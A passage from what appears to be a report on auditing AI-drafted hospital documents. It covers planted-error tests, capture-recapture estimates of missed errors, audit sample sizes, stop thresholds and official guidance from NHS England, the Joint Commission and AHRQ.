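Omissions are the hardest errors to plant. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and 55 of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Almost a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. If a hospital deletes only one sentence, the fact may still be in the note, and a nurse who reports no omission may be wrongly marked as having missed one.

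The method's other weakness is that it measures only how well the nurses find errors somebody thought to plant, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two people check the same drafts independently, a hospital can use the real errors they find to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of animals they can't see.

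Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If she found the same share of all the errors, then her 30 are 75% of the total, which must be 40. The formula gives the same answer:

estimated total = (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

Between them, they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain unseen.

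This estimate is usually too low because reviewers tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, as the dependence formula showed. In the earlier example of 500 errors, half easy and half hard, each reviewer finds 300, and 225 are on both lists, so the estimated total is (300 × 300) ÷ 225 = 400. Together they have found 375 different errors, so the estimated number remaining is 25, but the true number is 125.

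Errors in a shared source make this worse, since neither reviewer can find them and the formula can't account for them. A hospital should treat the result as a minimum. The method is still useful for detecting a problem, because if even the minimum is unacceptable, the hospital doesn't need a better estimate.

### How many finished drafts to audit

Neither method shows how many errors reach the insurer or the record. Measuring that requires someone to compare a random sample of finished documents with the best available source for each, such as the recording for a note.

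If an audit of 300 finished summaries finds no serious error, the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%, though the rate may not be zero. If 1% of all summaries contained a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When every audited summary is clean, dividing three by the number audited gives this upper limit approximately, so the limit for 100 summaries is about 3%.

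This assumes that the auditor finds every error. If she spots only 60% of flawed summaries, 300 clean results put the true rate below about 1.7%. The hospital can plant errors to test the auditor too.

Auditing six summaries a week takes about a year to reach 300, which is too slow to detect a bad software update. After an update, the hospital might audit 100 summaries in the first fortnight, which would take about 120 hours based on the earlier timings, or check only the most important facts in each.

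### Signs that a check is failing

A hospital can watch for trouble between audits, although most warning signs also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses approve two-page summaries within seconds | They read the chart first and opened the draft last | Log of which parts of the chart they opened |
| Approvals bunch at the end of a shift | They check during the day and sign later | Times at which they opened each chart |
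| Checkers change wording but almost never facts | The drafts are accurate | Planted errors |
| The second checker never finds anything | The first checker is thorough | Planted errors sent straight to the second |
| Insurers or patients report errors before staff do | A few errors get past any check | Random audit |

Staff may check less carefully as they get used to good drafts, so a catch rate measured in the first month may overstate the rate in the twelfth. Repeating the planted-error test would show any decline.

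The figures vendors collect are a poor substitute. In HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026), the scribe company Abridge says it compares new versions of a model with old ones and, after release, monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments. Edits and ratings, like Acentra's thumbs-down rate, can't reveal the errors that clinicians overlook.

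### When to stop using a tool

Before seeing the results, a hospital should decide what would make it stop using AI drafts, because afterwards the time saved becomes a reason to continue. Suppose it decides that no more than 2% of finished summaries may contain a serious error. If an audit of 300 summaries finds 12 with serious errors, the rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 6.9%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the hospital should stop. If the audit finds eight, the interval is 1.4% to 5.2%, which includes the limit, so the result is inconclusive. The hospital could then require a full second check of every draft while it audits more summaries.

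Some problems justify stopping use of an AI tool without setting a percentage threshold. One is a dangerous error that keeps recurring for the same reason, such as an AI scribe that repeatedly omits allergies. Another is a vendor changing the model without notice, since earlier measurements may no longer apply. A hospital should also stop if the same auditors find more serious errors in its finished AI-assisted documents than in those staff wrote without AI, or if checking a draft properly takes longer than writing the document.

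A hospital can stop using the drafting software after a bad audit only if it still has enough staff to do the work without it. If it has cut its utilisation review staff because the software drafts faster, it may have too few.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 consistently requires the person who uses an AI draft to review it, but offers little help in judging whether the review works.

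NHS England gives the most definite instructions for the check itself. It says clinicians must review a scribe's notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct errors before the notes enter the record, but it doesn't specify how soon. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) focuses more on whether to use a tool at all. It advises clinicians who aren't satisfied with the evidence of a tool's accuracy and safety to reconsider using it, in consultation with their organisation.

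American and English advice on monitoring differs. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission (which accredits hospitals) and the Coalition for Health AI (an industry coalition), recommends more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and only periodic checks for tools that help with documentation or administration. Periodic checks are reasonable for a UR summary but too infrequent for an ambient scribe, because clinicians later use its notes to prescribe. The document also tells hospitals to consider how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong. A scribe should score high on both, since it can leave an allergy out of a note.

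NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for continuing audits of clinical documentation, and for hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. This is better advice than guidance that a hospital could meet with the manufacturer's own star ratings and edit counts.

NHS England's July 2026 letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, makes the human check more important because it says that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under current rules. Earlier guidance had said that AI summarising would probably make a product a device. The letter also tells hospital boards to consider automation bias and to secure contract rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the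 supplier updates its model.

American hospitals have even less outside assurance. HealthDay quotes Raj Ratwani, a MedStar Health researcher who studies how people use technology, as saying in May 2026 that no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software. By then the government had also proposed rules that would drop requirements for developers to test record systems with doctors and nurses and to be more open about AI tools.

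AHRQ comes closest to questioning the reliance on human checking. It describes the clinician as the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. No official guidance found so far sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers should catch, a sample size for audits or an error rate at which a hospital should stop using an AI tool. Only the advice on translations suggests a second reader. NHS England plans to publish guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027.
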